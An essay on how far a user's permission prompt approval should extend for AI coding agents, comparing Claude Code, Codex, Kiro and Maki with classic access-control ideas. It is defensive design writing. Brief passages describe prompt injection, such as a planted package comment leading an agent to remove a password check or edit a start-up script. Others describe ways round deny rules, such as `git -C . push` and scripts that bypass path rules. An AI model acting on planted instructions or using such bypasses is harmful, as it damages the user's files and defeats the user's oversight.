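# How far a user's permission to edit files should extend when an AI agent acts on its own

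## What it means to let an agent write to files

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands to carry out a task a person has set. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do this on a programmer's own computer and files. A wrong edit can destroy work, so the program around the model stops before some actions and shows the user a permission prompt, which asks whether the agent may go ahead. The user can often approve many later actions at once by choosing something like "yes, and don't ask again". The open questions are then which later actions that approval covers, how long it lasts and how the user can withdraw it.

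Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a module, `src/auth`, to `src/identity`. The module is a folder of 12 files that handle logging in. It belongs to a repository, which is a project folder with a recorded history of its changes. The repository has 4,000 files, and 140 of them import the module, meaning they refer to it by name to use its code. Renaming the folder breaks those 140 files until someone updates the name in each.

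### From the model to the disk

The model only produces text, so a separate program has to act on that text to change a file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop over a growing list of messages, which begins with standing instructions and the user's request. The model takes in the list and returns a next step. If that step is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the surrounding program parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the list, and the model takes its next turn. This program, called the harness, is ordinary software that also enforces permissions on the model's tool calls.

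In the renaming task, an early tool call might name the edit tool, the path `src/auth/login.py`, a line of old text and a line of new text. Nothing on the disk has changed at this point. In Claude Code, whose permission system Anthropic documents at length, the call then goes through these steps:

1. Hooks run. A hook is a script, usually the user's or the employer's own, that inspects the call and can block it, force a prompt or waive one.
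2. The harness compares the call with its stored rules: deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match in that order decides, however specific a later rule may be, so a deny rule on all `aws` commands beats an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`. A hook that waives the prompt does not override a deny or ask rule.
3. The session's permission mode, a general setting for how much may run without a question, settles some of the remaining calls.
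4. Whatever is still open becomes a permission prompt, which shows the proposed action and the possible answers. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the work goes on. In the main conversation, a bare refusal stops the turn.
5. After a yes, the edit tool opens the file at that path and requests a write from the operating system, which makes a check of its own before the new text reaches the disk.

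Steps 1 to 4 happen outside the model, so if the user types "leave the billing folder alone" into the conversation, that influences what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Pirch and colleagues observe that security advice in the instruction files many agents load at the start also works only through the model, so later text in the conversation can override it.

Not every user sees the prompt in step 4. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits, but Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283 onwards, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The renaming example assumes Manual mode because the limits of an approval are easiest to examine when a person gives it. A classifier faces much the same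 problem when it has to judge whether something the user said earlier covers the agent's next action.

### What the agent can reach and when it must ask

Permission systems for agents have to settle both what an agent can touch and when it must stop and ask. These are easy to confuse because both seem to describe what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to running Codex safely, treats them as separate settings. The sandbox mode sets technical limits, such as where Codex can write and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex must get approval before acting.

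A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on a process, regardless of what the user or the model has approved. By default, Codex can write only within the workspace, which means the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and it has no network access. The workspace's `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git stores the project's history, is read-only. Under this setting, an agent that damages the working files cannot alter the history the user would need to restore them.

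The difference between the settings matters once the agent runs a program. Instead of calling the edit tool 140 times, the agent may write and run a short Python script that corrects the import line everywhere. The harness can request approval for that one command, but the 140 writes then happen inside a process that makes no tool calls. Anthropic warns that its rules on file paths do not apply to a script that opens files itself. Claude Code's sandbox does cover these writes, because it uses operating system limits that bind a command and every further process the command starts. According to Anthropic's instructions, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. But the sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, and *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides for a university course, lists this as a point that people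 commonly misunderstand.

Attacks on the agent are another reason to want a limit outside the harness. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems, and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process incoming text. An attacker who subverts the part that handles hostile input therefore already has the same privileges as the part that guards the files. The study excluded coding agents on the grounds that their environments have tighter boundaries, so its result does not transfer directly to Claude Code or Codex. Still, Anthropic similarly argues for using permissions and a sandbox together because the sandbox keeps working even if a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads, has misled the model.

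Approval prompts and sandboxing can be set independently. If a user turns off all of Codex's approval prompts but leaves the sandbox on, the agent can edit any ordinary file in the workspace without asking, but none outside it. If the user instead approves each command by hand with no sandbox, an approved command can access anything the user's account can. With Claude Code's sandbox on, most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt by default, because the sandbox already limits what they can access.

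This trade is of limited help with the renaming task, because the workspace contains all 4,000 files and a sandbox around it doesn't distinguish between a file that imports `src/auth` and one that has nothing to do with logging in. Codex's usual preset, for example, permits edits anywhere in the workspace without asking, so a user who gives Codex the renaming task isn't prompted before the first edit. By choosing the preset, the user has already approved edits to the whole folder. OpenAI recommends this preset for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders, presumably because version control makes a bad edit easy to undo.

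### One file and the ways to guard it

The vocabulary for permissions is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. When a user's account has permission to edit the file `src/auth/login.py`, the account is the principal and the file is the resource, meaning the thing being protected.

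One way to protect a file is with an access control list, a record kept with the file of who may do what to it. For example, the user's account may read and write the file, colleagues may read it, and everyone else has no access. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the account the program runs under against the list. Ordinary Unix file permissions are a compressed version of the same idea.

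A capability is what Saltzer and Schroeder call an "unforgeable ticket", which identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it, so the system does not need to look up who the holder is. A path such as `src/auth/login.py` is not a capability, because any program can write the string down. Everyday operating systems do have something close to a capability, the file descriptor. When a program opens a file, it receives this number, which stands for an entry in a table that the program cannot access directly. The entry refers to the opened file and carries the right to read it, write it or both. A program cannot forge an entry, but it can pass one to another program. This makes capabilities convenient for granting access to exactly one file, though revoking that access is harder than removing a name from an access list.

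Most programs on a desktop computer run with ambient authority, which means they get their permissions from the user's account and can use them just by naming a resource. When an agent's edit tool tries to write to `src/auth/login.py`, the operating system checks the user's permissions and allows the write. It would allow a write to the user's tax records on the same grounds. The request can't specify that the program is opening the file for a renaming task and that the write should fail if the task doesn't need it. The access control list treats the agent and the user as the same principal, so any distinction between them has to come from the harness or a sandbox.

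### Far more power than the task needs

An agent that runs under its user's account without a sandbox can therefore do everything the account can. The renaming task, as the user described it, touches at most 152 files (the 12 in the folder and the 140 that import it), which is under 4 percent of the repository. The account can write to all 4,000 files in the repository, to the user's other projects, and to the start-up script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Nobody decided that the task needed this much access. Such access is more dangerous with an agent than with a program that does roughly what its developers wrote in advance, because an agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly based on text it has just read.

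Security engineers measure such an excess against the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," and compare this principle with the military rule of "need-to-know". Their main reason is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

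Applying the principle literally to an agent causes problems. A harness that showed a separate prompt for each of 152 edits would come close to satisfying it, but the user would learn to press "yes" without reading. Saltzer and Schroeder also included a principle of psychological acceptability, by which they mean that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. They offered all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

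The harder problem, at least for an agent, is determining what is "necessary to complete the job". The job here is described in one sentence of English. Neither the user nor the harness has a list of the 140 importing files when the first prompt appears. The agent has to search for them, and may find a configuration file or a test that also needs changing. So the least set of privileges is partly unknown when the user grants them.

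### What the user grants with one answer

A grant is a recorded permission. A complete grant has five fields: who may act, which operations they may perform, a selector that identifies the resources, the conditions that must hold, and a lifetime. The operations and selector together make up the grant's scope. Its persistence is how long it stays in force and which later sessions, tasks or helper agents inherit it. An ordinary access control list records who may perform which operations on which resource, and its entries remain in force until someone removes them.

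Real permission rules tend to omit some of the fields. A Claude Code rule such as `Edit(src/auth/**)` gives an operation and a selector, here everything under the folder. It doesn't state who it applies to or how long it lasts, which depend on where the harness stores the rule. A user who clicks an answer on a prompt specifies even less. In Anthropic's sample prompt for the command `npm test`, the option that grants lasting permission reads "don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. The agent proposed one command, and the harness broadened it into a family of commands for the user to accept.

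Now let the user, in Manual mode, approve the agent's first edit to `src/auth/login.py` with "don't ask again". Reasonable people could write very different grants on the basis of that answer:

| Field | A narrow reading | A wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who | This agent, in this session | Any agent the user runs in this repository, helpers included |
| Operations | Change text in an existing file | Create, change, rename and delete |
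| Selector | `src/auth/login.py` | Every file in the repository |
| Conditions | Only in the service of the renaming | None |
| Lifetime | Until the renaming is done | Until the user withdraws it |

Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should check every access to every object, and they wanted designers to be sceptical of proposals to save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check. They had the machine's effort in mind. "Don't ask again" saves the user's effort, but it too is a remembered result, and somebody has to say which later actions it answers for. In the renaming task at least these are in doubt:

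- A second edit to `src/auth/login.py`. The file and the operation are the same as before, but the user has not seen the new text.
- A new file, `src/auth/tokens.py`. It sits in the folder the user was looking at, and it did not exist when the user answered.
- The rename itself. The agent would probably do it with a shell command rather than the edit tool, and afterwards the path in the original prompt leads nowhere.
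- Edits to the 140 importing files. All of them lie outside `src/auth`, and the task fails without them.
- A deletion that passes through a link. Suppose `src/auth/shared` is a link, an entry that leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. If the agent clears out leftovers under `src/auth/shared`, the path lies inside the module and the files it deletes do not.
- An edit the next day. The renaming is finished, the user returns with a bug to fix, and the agent proposes a change to the same login code.

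## Which files and operations an approval covers

Most of these doubtful cases depend on two fields of the grant, the operations it allows and the selector that specifies which files it covers. Permission prompts tend to combine the two.

### What "write" includes

Unix has no single operation that matches everything people mean by writing to a file. The renaming task alone could use seven:

| Operation | Example in the renaming task | What Unix checks |
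|---|---|---|
| Change contents | Correct an import line | The file's own permissions |
| Truncate | Cut a file to zero length before writing the new version | The file's own permissions |
| Create | Add `src/auth/tokens.py` | The folder that will hold it |
| Delete | Remove a leftover file | The folder that holds it |
| Rename | Turn `src/auth` into `src/identity` | The folders that hold the old and new names |
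| Link | Leave a link called `src/auth` so that old imports still work | The folder that will hold the link |
| Change mode | Mark a script as executable | Who owns the file |

When a program renames or deletes a file on Unix, the system checks whether the user may write to the folder that holds the file. This is because a folder is a table that pairs names with stored files, and renaming or deleting a file changes the table but leaves the file's contents alone. The Linux manual page *rename(2)* and *rename(3p)*, the corresponding page for the POSIX standard that Unix-like systems share, both list a lack of write permission on the folder holding the old or the new path as a reason for a rename to fail.

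Permission to edit a file does not by itself include permission to rename or delete it. A colleague who can write to `login.py` but not to the folder `src/auth` can replace every line of the file but can't rename or delete it. If the colleague can instead write to the folder but not to the file, they can't edit the file but can usually delete it and put a different one in its place under the same name, though shared folders such as `/tmp` normally have a setting that prevents this.

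The operations still overlap in their effects. Truncating a file destroys its text just as deleting it does, and deleting a file and creating another can have the same effect as an edit. If a harness allows edits freely but prompts before each deletion, an agent needs approval to remove a file but can erase its contents without asking.

Unix doesn't apply any of these distinctions between an agent and its user, because the user's account normally has all seven powers over its own folders, but a sandbox could. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page lists separate rights for writing to a file, truncating it, removing it, making a new one and making a symbolic link. According to the copy of the manual hosted by the programming course CS50, the right to remove or rename a file applies to the contents of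 a folder, as in ordinary Unix permissions. A sandbox built on Landlock could let an agent change the text of everything in `src/auth` and refuse every deletion. It couldn't separately control mode changes, because the kernel's list has no right for them. Refusing deletions would also break programs that save a file by writing a new copy and moving it over the old one.

Coding tools use coarser categories, presumably for convenience. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, the guide to a newer Codex permission system still in beta, `write` access to a path includes creating, renaming and deleting files under it. Kiro's *Permissions*, the equivalent guide for a coding environment with a built-in agent, puts writing, editing and deleting in one category, `fs_write`. Claude Code partly separates these operations. Its `Edit` rules govern the built-in tools that create and change files, but the agent normally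 deletes or renames files with the shell commands `rm` and `mv`, which have their own rules. In Manual mode, lasting permission to edit `login.py` therefore doesn't let the agent run `rm` on it.

### A list made now or a pattern checked later

A selector can be a fixed list of files or a pattern such as `src/auth/**`. With a list, the harness records particular files when the user approves, and later checks whether a proposed edit is to one of them. With a pattern, it stores the pattern itself and tests each proposed path against it at the time of the edit.

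A fixed list of the files that exist at the time of approval covers only those files, while a path pattern also covers matching files created later. If the agent creates `src/auth/tokens.py` after the approval, the pattern `src/auth/**` covers it but the list doesn't. A list could also include paths where no file exists yet, such as `src/identity/login.py`, but someone would have to foresee each one.

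Permission to edit a folder is normally a pattern that matches any file in it, even if the user was thinking of the 12 files there that day. As files are added, the permission extends to files the user didn't have in mind when granting it.

Lists are safer for allowing files, and patterns are safer for forbidding them. An outdated list of allowed files causes an unnecessary prompt, but an outdated list of forbidden files can let the agent reach a sensitive file that nobody had seen when the list was made. It therefore makes sense to allow narrowly and forbid broadly, and Claude Code does this with one common kind of pattern. According to Anthropic, `src/**` in an allow rule matches only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder, while in a deny rule it matches any `src` folder at any depth.

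A Codex user might deny access to `**/*.env`, a pattern for files that often contain passwords and keys. OpenAI says that on Linux and Windows, Codex may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, searching down to a depth that the user sets. The rule would presumably not cover a matching file that appears later or lies deeper than the search went.

The renaming task includes the importing files because of a line inside each one, but both kinds of path pattern match only paths. Unless the 140 importing files share a folder or naming scheme that other files lack, the user has to accept either a long list or a pattern that covers too much.

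### Prompts saved and surplus files

How much is too much? Suppose the agent makes one edit to each of the 152 files with its edit tool. Suppose also that the 140 importing files sit in 20 folders outside `src/auth`, and that those folders hold 600 files between them. Leaving aside the command that renames the module's folder, different sizes of grant work out as follows:

| Each approval covers | Prompts | Files reached | Reached but not needed |
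|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 152 | 152 | 0 |
| One file | 152 | 152 | 0 |
| One folder | 21 | 612 | 460 |
| The whole repository | 1 | 4,000 | 3,848 |

Approval by call and approval by file take the same number of prompts here only because the agent gets every edit right the first time. If it has to edit each file a second time, approval by call takes 304 prompts, while approval by file still takes 152.

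Approving edits by folder instead of by file saves 131 prompts and exposes 460 extra files, or about 3.5 files per prompt saved. Approving the whole repository saves only 20 more prompts and exposes another 3,388 files, or about 169 per prompt. The folder figures depend on the invented layout and would be worse for a project that keeps everything in a few large folders, but the bottom row holds for any layout.

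The surplus of 3,848 is the number of extra files that a mistake or an attack could affect. It doesn't predict damage, because an agent with permission to edit those files will mostly leave them alone. Each file also counts equally, although one deployment script may matter more than a thousand files of test data.

The repository grant looks even broader relative to the task when we count operations as well as files. If "write" includes deleting and renaming as well as editing, the grant allows three operations on each of 4,000 existing files, or 12,000 combinations. The task requires 152 edits and renaming one folder.

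### Approving an action or approving a file

A user can approve a particular action after seeing the proposed command or new text, or approve a resource, such as a file or folder, and let the agent decide what to do with it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 primary sources and concludes that a system should authorize each tool call when it happens, because a broad grant at the start comes too early. Until the call is made, the system can't compare the proposed operation and its arguments with what the user delegated, or check where the content behind the proposal came from.

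That last comparison matters a great deal for an agent, as two possible edits to `login.py` show. One corrects an import, and the other removes the password check because the agent followed an instruction in a downloaded package's comment. Both are the same operation on the same file, so permission to edit `login.py` covers both. Someone who reviews each edit can at least tell them apart. Surapani and colleagues don't claim that the principle is new. It applies to tool calls the check on every access that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, and its support is an argument from the literature rather than a trial with users.

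When a user approves an action, its description may not determine which files will change, as with the Python script that corrects every import. Rules that match commands can also miss equivalent ones. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses `git push` but doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. Even a perfect reviewer of single actions might miss their combined effect. Surapani and colleagues count limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in existing systems.

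The best argument for approving resources is that a boundary around `src/auth` stays the same whichever program writes the files, provided that a sandbox enforces it. Users can also state such a boundary before they know what the agent will do, and check it afterwards by looking at which files changed. However, the boundary doesn't prevent the agent from removing the password check.

The two kinds of approval fail in different cases, so it seems reasonable to combine them. The user could limit which files the agent may edit during the whole task and, within those files, approve a few operations individually, such as deletions or changes to login code. That still leaves out the condition "only in the service of the renaming", which no rule about paths or commands can express.

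### The confused deputy

Capability-based security addresses a different problem, which is that ordinary programs name a file in one step and get permission to use it in another. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story of how this went wrong about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
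2. The staff wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in the file `(SYSX)STAT`. To make this work, they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in its home directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing information, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output.
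4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested the file for writing.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The compiler is the deputy in the title because it acts for others with their authority. It had authority from the customer who ran it and from the company that installed it. It needed the company's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file.

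Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to `(SYSX)BILL`, but that wasn't the only sensitive file, and the compiler would have to be changed whenever someone added another. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

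Under the capability approach, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file from the start, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. In Hardy's words, a capability "both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there". A customer who has no right to change the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and typing the file's name achieves nothing. UT Austin's teaching slides, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file under its own limited authority and passes the file descriptor to the compiler.

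*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capabilities and access control lists are fundamentally different in a formal model of programs. This settled, for that model, a long-running dispute about whether the two differ only in presentation. The paper also formally defines what it means for a program to be free from confused-deputy attacks.

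An agent running under its user's account is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the user's account, but the file names can come from anything it reads. If a comment in a downloaded package tells the agent to "update" the user's terminal start-up script, the agent has the right to change that script, even though whoever wrote the comment does not. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy for this reason. With capabilities, the agent could not use a path in the comment to open the script unless someone had already given it a capability for that file.

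### File pickers, and an agent that picks for itself

The browser window for uploading a photo, which most people have used, works much like a capability system. The window lists the user's files, but the web page has no access to that list and receives only the file the user chooses. Choosing a photo both identifies it and gives the page the right to read it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission question.

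Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended this idea from files to cameras, locations, contacts and other resources. In their design, an application includes a control that belongs to the system, called an access control gadget. For example, a photo application displays the system's camera button, and when the user presses it, the system takes a picture and gives it to the application. The application can't draw on the gadget or fake a click. The gadget becomes active only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so a gadget that suddenly appears under the user's finger won't respond. Their picker for documents and other content gives the application only the item that the user selects, and the picker itself gets no access to that item.

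This seems to match what people expect. In a survey of 186 people, Roesner and colleagues found that most thought an application should not be able to use the camera, location or text messaging before the user pressed the relevant button. They also examined 100 popular Android applications and judged that 95 could work without full permanent access to the resources in the study. That figure doesn't apply to file editing, because the resources were ones such as cameras, microphones and calendars, and in most of those applications a person pressed a button each time.

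Roesner and colleagues call access that directly follows a user's action UI-coupled. Such access can stay close to least privilege because the action shows what the user wants. They call access at other times UI-decoupled and concede that it is harder to restrict to what the application needs.

With a file picker, the user in the renaming task could easily select `src/auth`, but doesn't know which 140 importing files to select and has asked the agent to find them. Selecting each one by hand would mean doing a good part of the agent's job. Nearly all of the agent's edits are UI-decoupled, since the user acts once, by typing a sentence, and the agent chooses the files some minutes later.

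One way to adapt the idea is to let the user pick the whole repository, which takes one click but brings back the surplus of 3,848 files. Another is to separate searching from editing. The agent could read and search all 4,000 files and list the ones it wants to change, and the harness would give it write capabilities for those files once the user approved. This keeps the precision of a fixed list, though approving a long list has its own difficulties. Instead of choosing the file, as with an ordinary picker, the user would review the agent's choice, which may have been influenced by something the agent read.

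*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends keeping approval for background access separate from approval for interactive access, and suggests that the best time to ask for background access may be when an application launches. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the start of a task, but that is when the user knows least about which files it will involve.

Capabilities wouldn't fully prevent the confusion either. The compiler's programmers could fix in advance which capability was for statistics and which was for debugging output. An agent with write capabilities for 152 files decides which to use partly by reading text, so it could still become a confused deputy within its own task if a malicious comment led it to damage one of those files. The other 3,848 files would be safe from its edits, which is a large improvement.

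### What an approval becomes in current tools

The coding tools here store rules about paths or set a boundary around folders, and none gives the model a capability for each file. They differ in how much a single approval covers.

Claude Code ties approvals closely to what the user saw. Anthropic says that when a user approves a file path with "don't ask again", the resulting rule matches only that literal path. If the path contains a character with a special meaning in patterns, such as an asterisk or a square bracket, Claude Code treats it as an ordinary character. Otherwise, approving a file called `report[1].txt` could create a rule for a different file. The approval lasts for the session. Claude Code also offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything it would allow.

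Users who write their own rules can make more mistakes. In a project's settings, `Edit(/docs/**)` refers to a folder inside the project, but in the user's personal settings it refers to one inside `~/.claude`. A path that starts at the root of the filesystem needs two slashes, not the one that Unix usually uses. A rule such as `Write(docs/**)` never matches anything, because Claude Code checks file paths only against `Edit` and `Read` rules.

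Accept-edits mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, is much broader. It lets Claude Code create and edit files in the working directory without asking, and also run the shell commands `mkdir`, `touch`, `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed` there. A user who turns it on has therefore also agreed to most deletions and renames. Claude Code still has to ask before changing some places, including paths outside the working directory and protected folders such as `.git`. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards in their editor or with `git diff`, but `git diff` won't show the deletion of a file that Git wasn't tracking.

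Codex grants write access by folder, rather than building up a list of files as the user answers prompts. The `writable_roots` setting helps determine which folders it can write to. Codex can send an approval request to a second agent instead of the user, but OpenAI specifies that this "does not expand" the writable roots. The beta permission system allows finer boundaries, so a user could make the repository writable, keep one folder in it read-only and deny access to another.

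When a user clicks "Always allow" in Kiro, the prompt expands to show a suggested pattern, which is usually broader than the action being approved. In one of Kiro's own examples, the exact path is `.env.local` and the suggested pattern is `.env*` or `**/.env*`. The second covers every file in the project whose name begins with `.env`, so a user who meant to allow a change to local test settings could also allow changes to the live system's passwords. The user can edit the pattern before confirming it, but first has to notice that it is too broad.

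The coding agent Maki widens an "always allow" approval without offering the user a choice of pattern. According to Maki's *Permissions*, choosing "always allow" for `/path/to/file.rs` creates a rule for `/path/to/**`, so that the answer stays useful beyond one file. Maki saves a refusal only for the exact item refused, so refusing an edit to one password file does not block an edit to a copy beside it. In practice, the widening may rarely come up, because Maki's defaults already allow edits to all paths without a prompt.

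The differences show up when the same user approves an edit to `src/auth/login.py` in the renaming task. The table assumes that the repository is the working folder, and for Maki that the user has managed to make edits prompt at all:

| What the user accepted | Create `src/auth/tokens.py` | Delete `login.py` | Edit the 140 importing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lasting approval of the path | Asks | Asks | Asks |
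| Claude Code, accept-edits mode | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Codex, repository as a writable root | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Kiro, rule for the exact path | Asks | Runs with the file tool | Asks |
| Kiro, rule for `src/**` | Runs | Runs with the file tool | Runs for those under `src` |
| Maki, rule for the folder | Runs | Asks, as a shell command | Asks |

An exception that works in one tool may not work in another. Suppose a user forbids changes to `~/Documents` but allows them in `~/Documents/codex`. In Codex's beta permission system, the more specific rule takes precedence, so the agent can write to the inner folder. Claude Code applies deny rules first, so equivalent rules block changes to the inner folder too.

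## How long an approval lasts

On Tuesday, the user from the renaming example starts a new session to fix a bug. The agent proposes a change to login code that it edited on Monday, when the renaming ended. Suppose the harness recognises the file under its new name, `src/identity/login.py`. Whether the user sees a prompt then depends on how long Monday's approval lasts, which few people think about when they answer a permission prompt.

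### From one call to for ever

| Lifetime | What ends it | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The tool call finishes | Nobody, so a second try at a failed edit needs a new answer |
| One task | Somebody marks the task as done | Any session that works on the task |
| One session | The user exits or, in some tools, clears the conversation | A resumed session, if the harness saved the approvals with the conversation |
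| One project | Somebody deletes the rule | Later sessions in the project, and sometimes in other copies of it |
| For ever | Somebody deletes the rule | Later sessions in every project on the machine |

A harness can detect when a call or a session ends, but deciding when a task has ended takes judgement. The renaming might be over when the last import is correct, when the tests pass or when a colleague accepts the changes. Harnesses often treat the end of the session as the end of the task, though a session can include several tasks or only part of one.

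It can also be unclear when a session ends. *Permissions Reference*, the guide to a small open-source coding agent, defines a session approval as one that the program keeps in memory until the user types `/clear` or `/new` or exits, so reopening the conversation the next day wouldn't restore it. If a harness instead saved approvals with the conversation, a user who resumed Monday's conversation on Tuesday would also restore Monday's permissions, perhaps without realising it.

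Where a project approval applies depends largely on how the harness identifies the project. The same small agent uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the path of the working folder, so approvals don't carry over to a second checkout of the repository in another folder. But if the user deletes the project and puts an unrelated one at the same path, the old approvals would probably apply to it. Claude Code saves lasting approvals in a settings file at the root of the Git repository. Anthropic says they also apply in worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to the same repository. A separate clone has its own root, so it presumably starts without them.

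A saved approval can also carry over to the next person who uses a machine or project. *Permission modes*, the data company Snowflake's guide to its coding agent Cortex Code, suggests clearing saved approvals before handing either one to someone else.

### Carrying Monday's answer forward

Any lifetime longer than one call relies on an argument like this:

1. The user approved action A.
2. Action B is like A in the respects that mattered to the user.
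3. Nothing relevant has changed since.
4. So the user has approved B.

Monday's edit to the login file corrected an import line. Tuesday's edit changes how the code treats an expired password.

The harness's record of the click is not enough to establish Premise 1, because the edit the user approved can be described as an edit to the login file, a one-line import correction or a step in the renaming. The harness has to store one of these descriptions, and the approval could cover Tuesday's edit only under the first.

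I expect most disagreement about the example to be over Premise 2, so I'll test it against two reasons the user might have had for saying yes. If the user said yes because Git can restore any file in the repository, that reason applies equally well on Tuesday. But if it was because a wrong import would make the tests fail at once, B differs from A in the respect that mattered, since a wrong password check might pass every test.

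Premise 3 depends on the same unknown reason. Overnight, a colleague may have merged other work, the user may have switched to the branch that goes to customers, or Monday's edits may have turned out badly and made the user less trusting. The harness could detect the first two changes, but detecting them wouldn't establish whether they matter. Requiring that the file be unchanged wouldn't work either, because the first approved edit would change the file and so cancel the approval.

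Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the user would approve B, not that the user has approved it. A neighbour who would lend a ladder again may still expect the borrower to ask. "Don't ask again" partly solves this problem because a user who chooses it, unlike one who only says yes, agrees to a rule that covers later actions. But the button's label usually includes a path or a command and not the purpose, so the rule can be wider than the user's reason for accepting it.

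The harness can't work out that reason from the click. Even if only five features of Monday's edit are considered (the file, the operation, the kind of change, the task and the day), any combination of them could have mattered to the user. That makes 32 possibilities, and the approval is consistent with all of them. If the user then refuses Tuesday's edit, which differs in the kind of change, the task and the day, at least one of those three must have mattered. The refusal rules out only the four combinations that include none of the three, which leaves 28.

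The user could state the reason for an approval, but the permission prompt may have no place for it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can comment on a single yes or no, but not on the options that allow an action for the rest of the session or save a rule. A comment on a single yes goes to the model after the action has run, so it doesn't narrow any stored rule. A classifier that reads the conversation could use the comment, but it might also wrongly treat a single approval as a standing one.

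### Checking again during use

A system can check again whether the grounds for an earlier approval still hold. Park and Sandhu (2004) proposed a general way to do this in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. They explain that in traditional access control, a right normally permits repeated access until somebody revokes it, and the system checks the right only before each access begins. Under usage control, or UCON, the system decides whether the right exists when somebody tries to use it, and can keep checking during use.

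The decision can draw on three kinds of requirement:

- An authorization compares attributes of the requester and the object, such as a person's role and a document's security label.
- An obligation is something the requester has to do, such as agree to provide a usage log.
- A condition concerns the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

Each kind of check can apply before or during use. Using a right can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on. For example, if a reader may print an e-book twice, each printing lowers the number left. Park and Sandhu combine the six types of check with four options for updating attributes (never, before, during or after use) and consider 16 of the 24 combinations useful in practice.

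In the renaming task, an authorization could require that the file is one of the 152 and has an edit left in its allowance. An obligation could make the agent run the tests after every 20 edits, and a condition could require that it is still Monday. If each file's allowance is one edit, correcting the import uses it up, and Tuesday's change needs a new prompt. But the agent may need more than one attempt at a file. If the allowance is three edits per file, a renaming that succeeds on the first attempt in every file uses 152 of the 456 permitted edits, and the other 304 remain available after the reason for allowing them has gone.

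The user probably wants the permission to last only while the renaming is under way. UCON can represent this requirement as an attribute or as a condition, and Park and Sandhu accept that the boundary between the two is somewhat fuzzy. But UCON doesn't determine when the renaming has finished. If the agent reports that, the agent controls when its own permission ends.

Checks during use matter little for a single edit, which takes a fraction of a second, but they matter more for the Python script that corrects all 140 imports. Park and Sandhu's example of an ongoing authorization is a repeated check for revocation that can cut off access immediately. They said this was rarely implemented. Casbin, an open-source access-control project, now offers a UCON extension with ongoing checks. However, stopping the script after 70 files would leave the other 70 importing a module that no longer exists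 under that name. A harness that ends a permission mid-command therefore also needs a way to finish or undo the work.

### Expiry rules in sudo, Android and browsers

The Unix program sudo runs a command with another user's powers, usually the administrator's. After typing a password, the user can by default run more sudo commands for five minutes without retyping it, and each command restarts the five minutes. According to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, dated November 2023, sudo normally keeps a separate record for each terminal. It also stores when the login session started, which helps to stop anyone reusing the record after the user logs out.

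Administrators can change the limit. According to ATO Pathways' *Sudo*, setting it to 0 requires approval every time, and setting it to a negative number means an approval never expires. A Linux security checklist, Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL7 STIG v2.0.0 STIG.audit*, forbids negative values.

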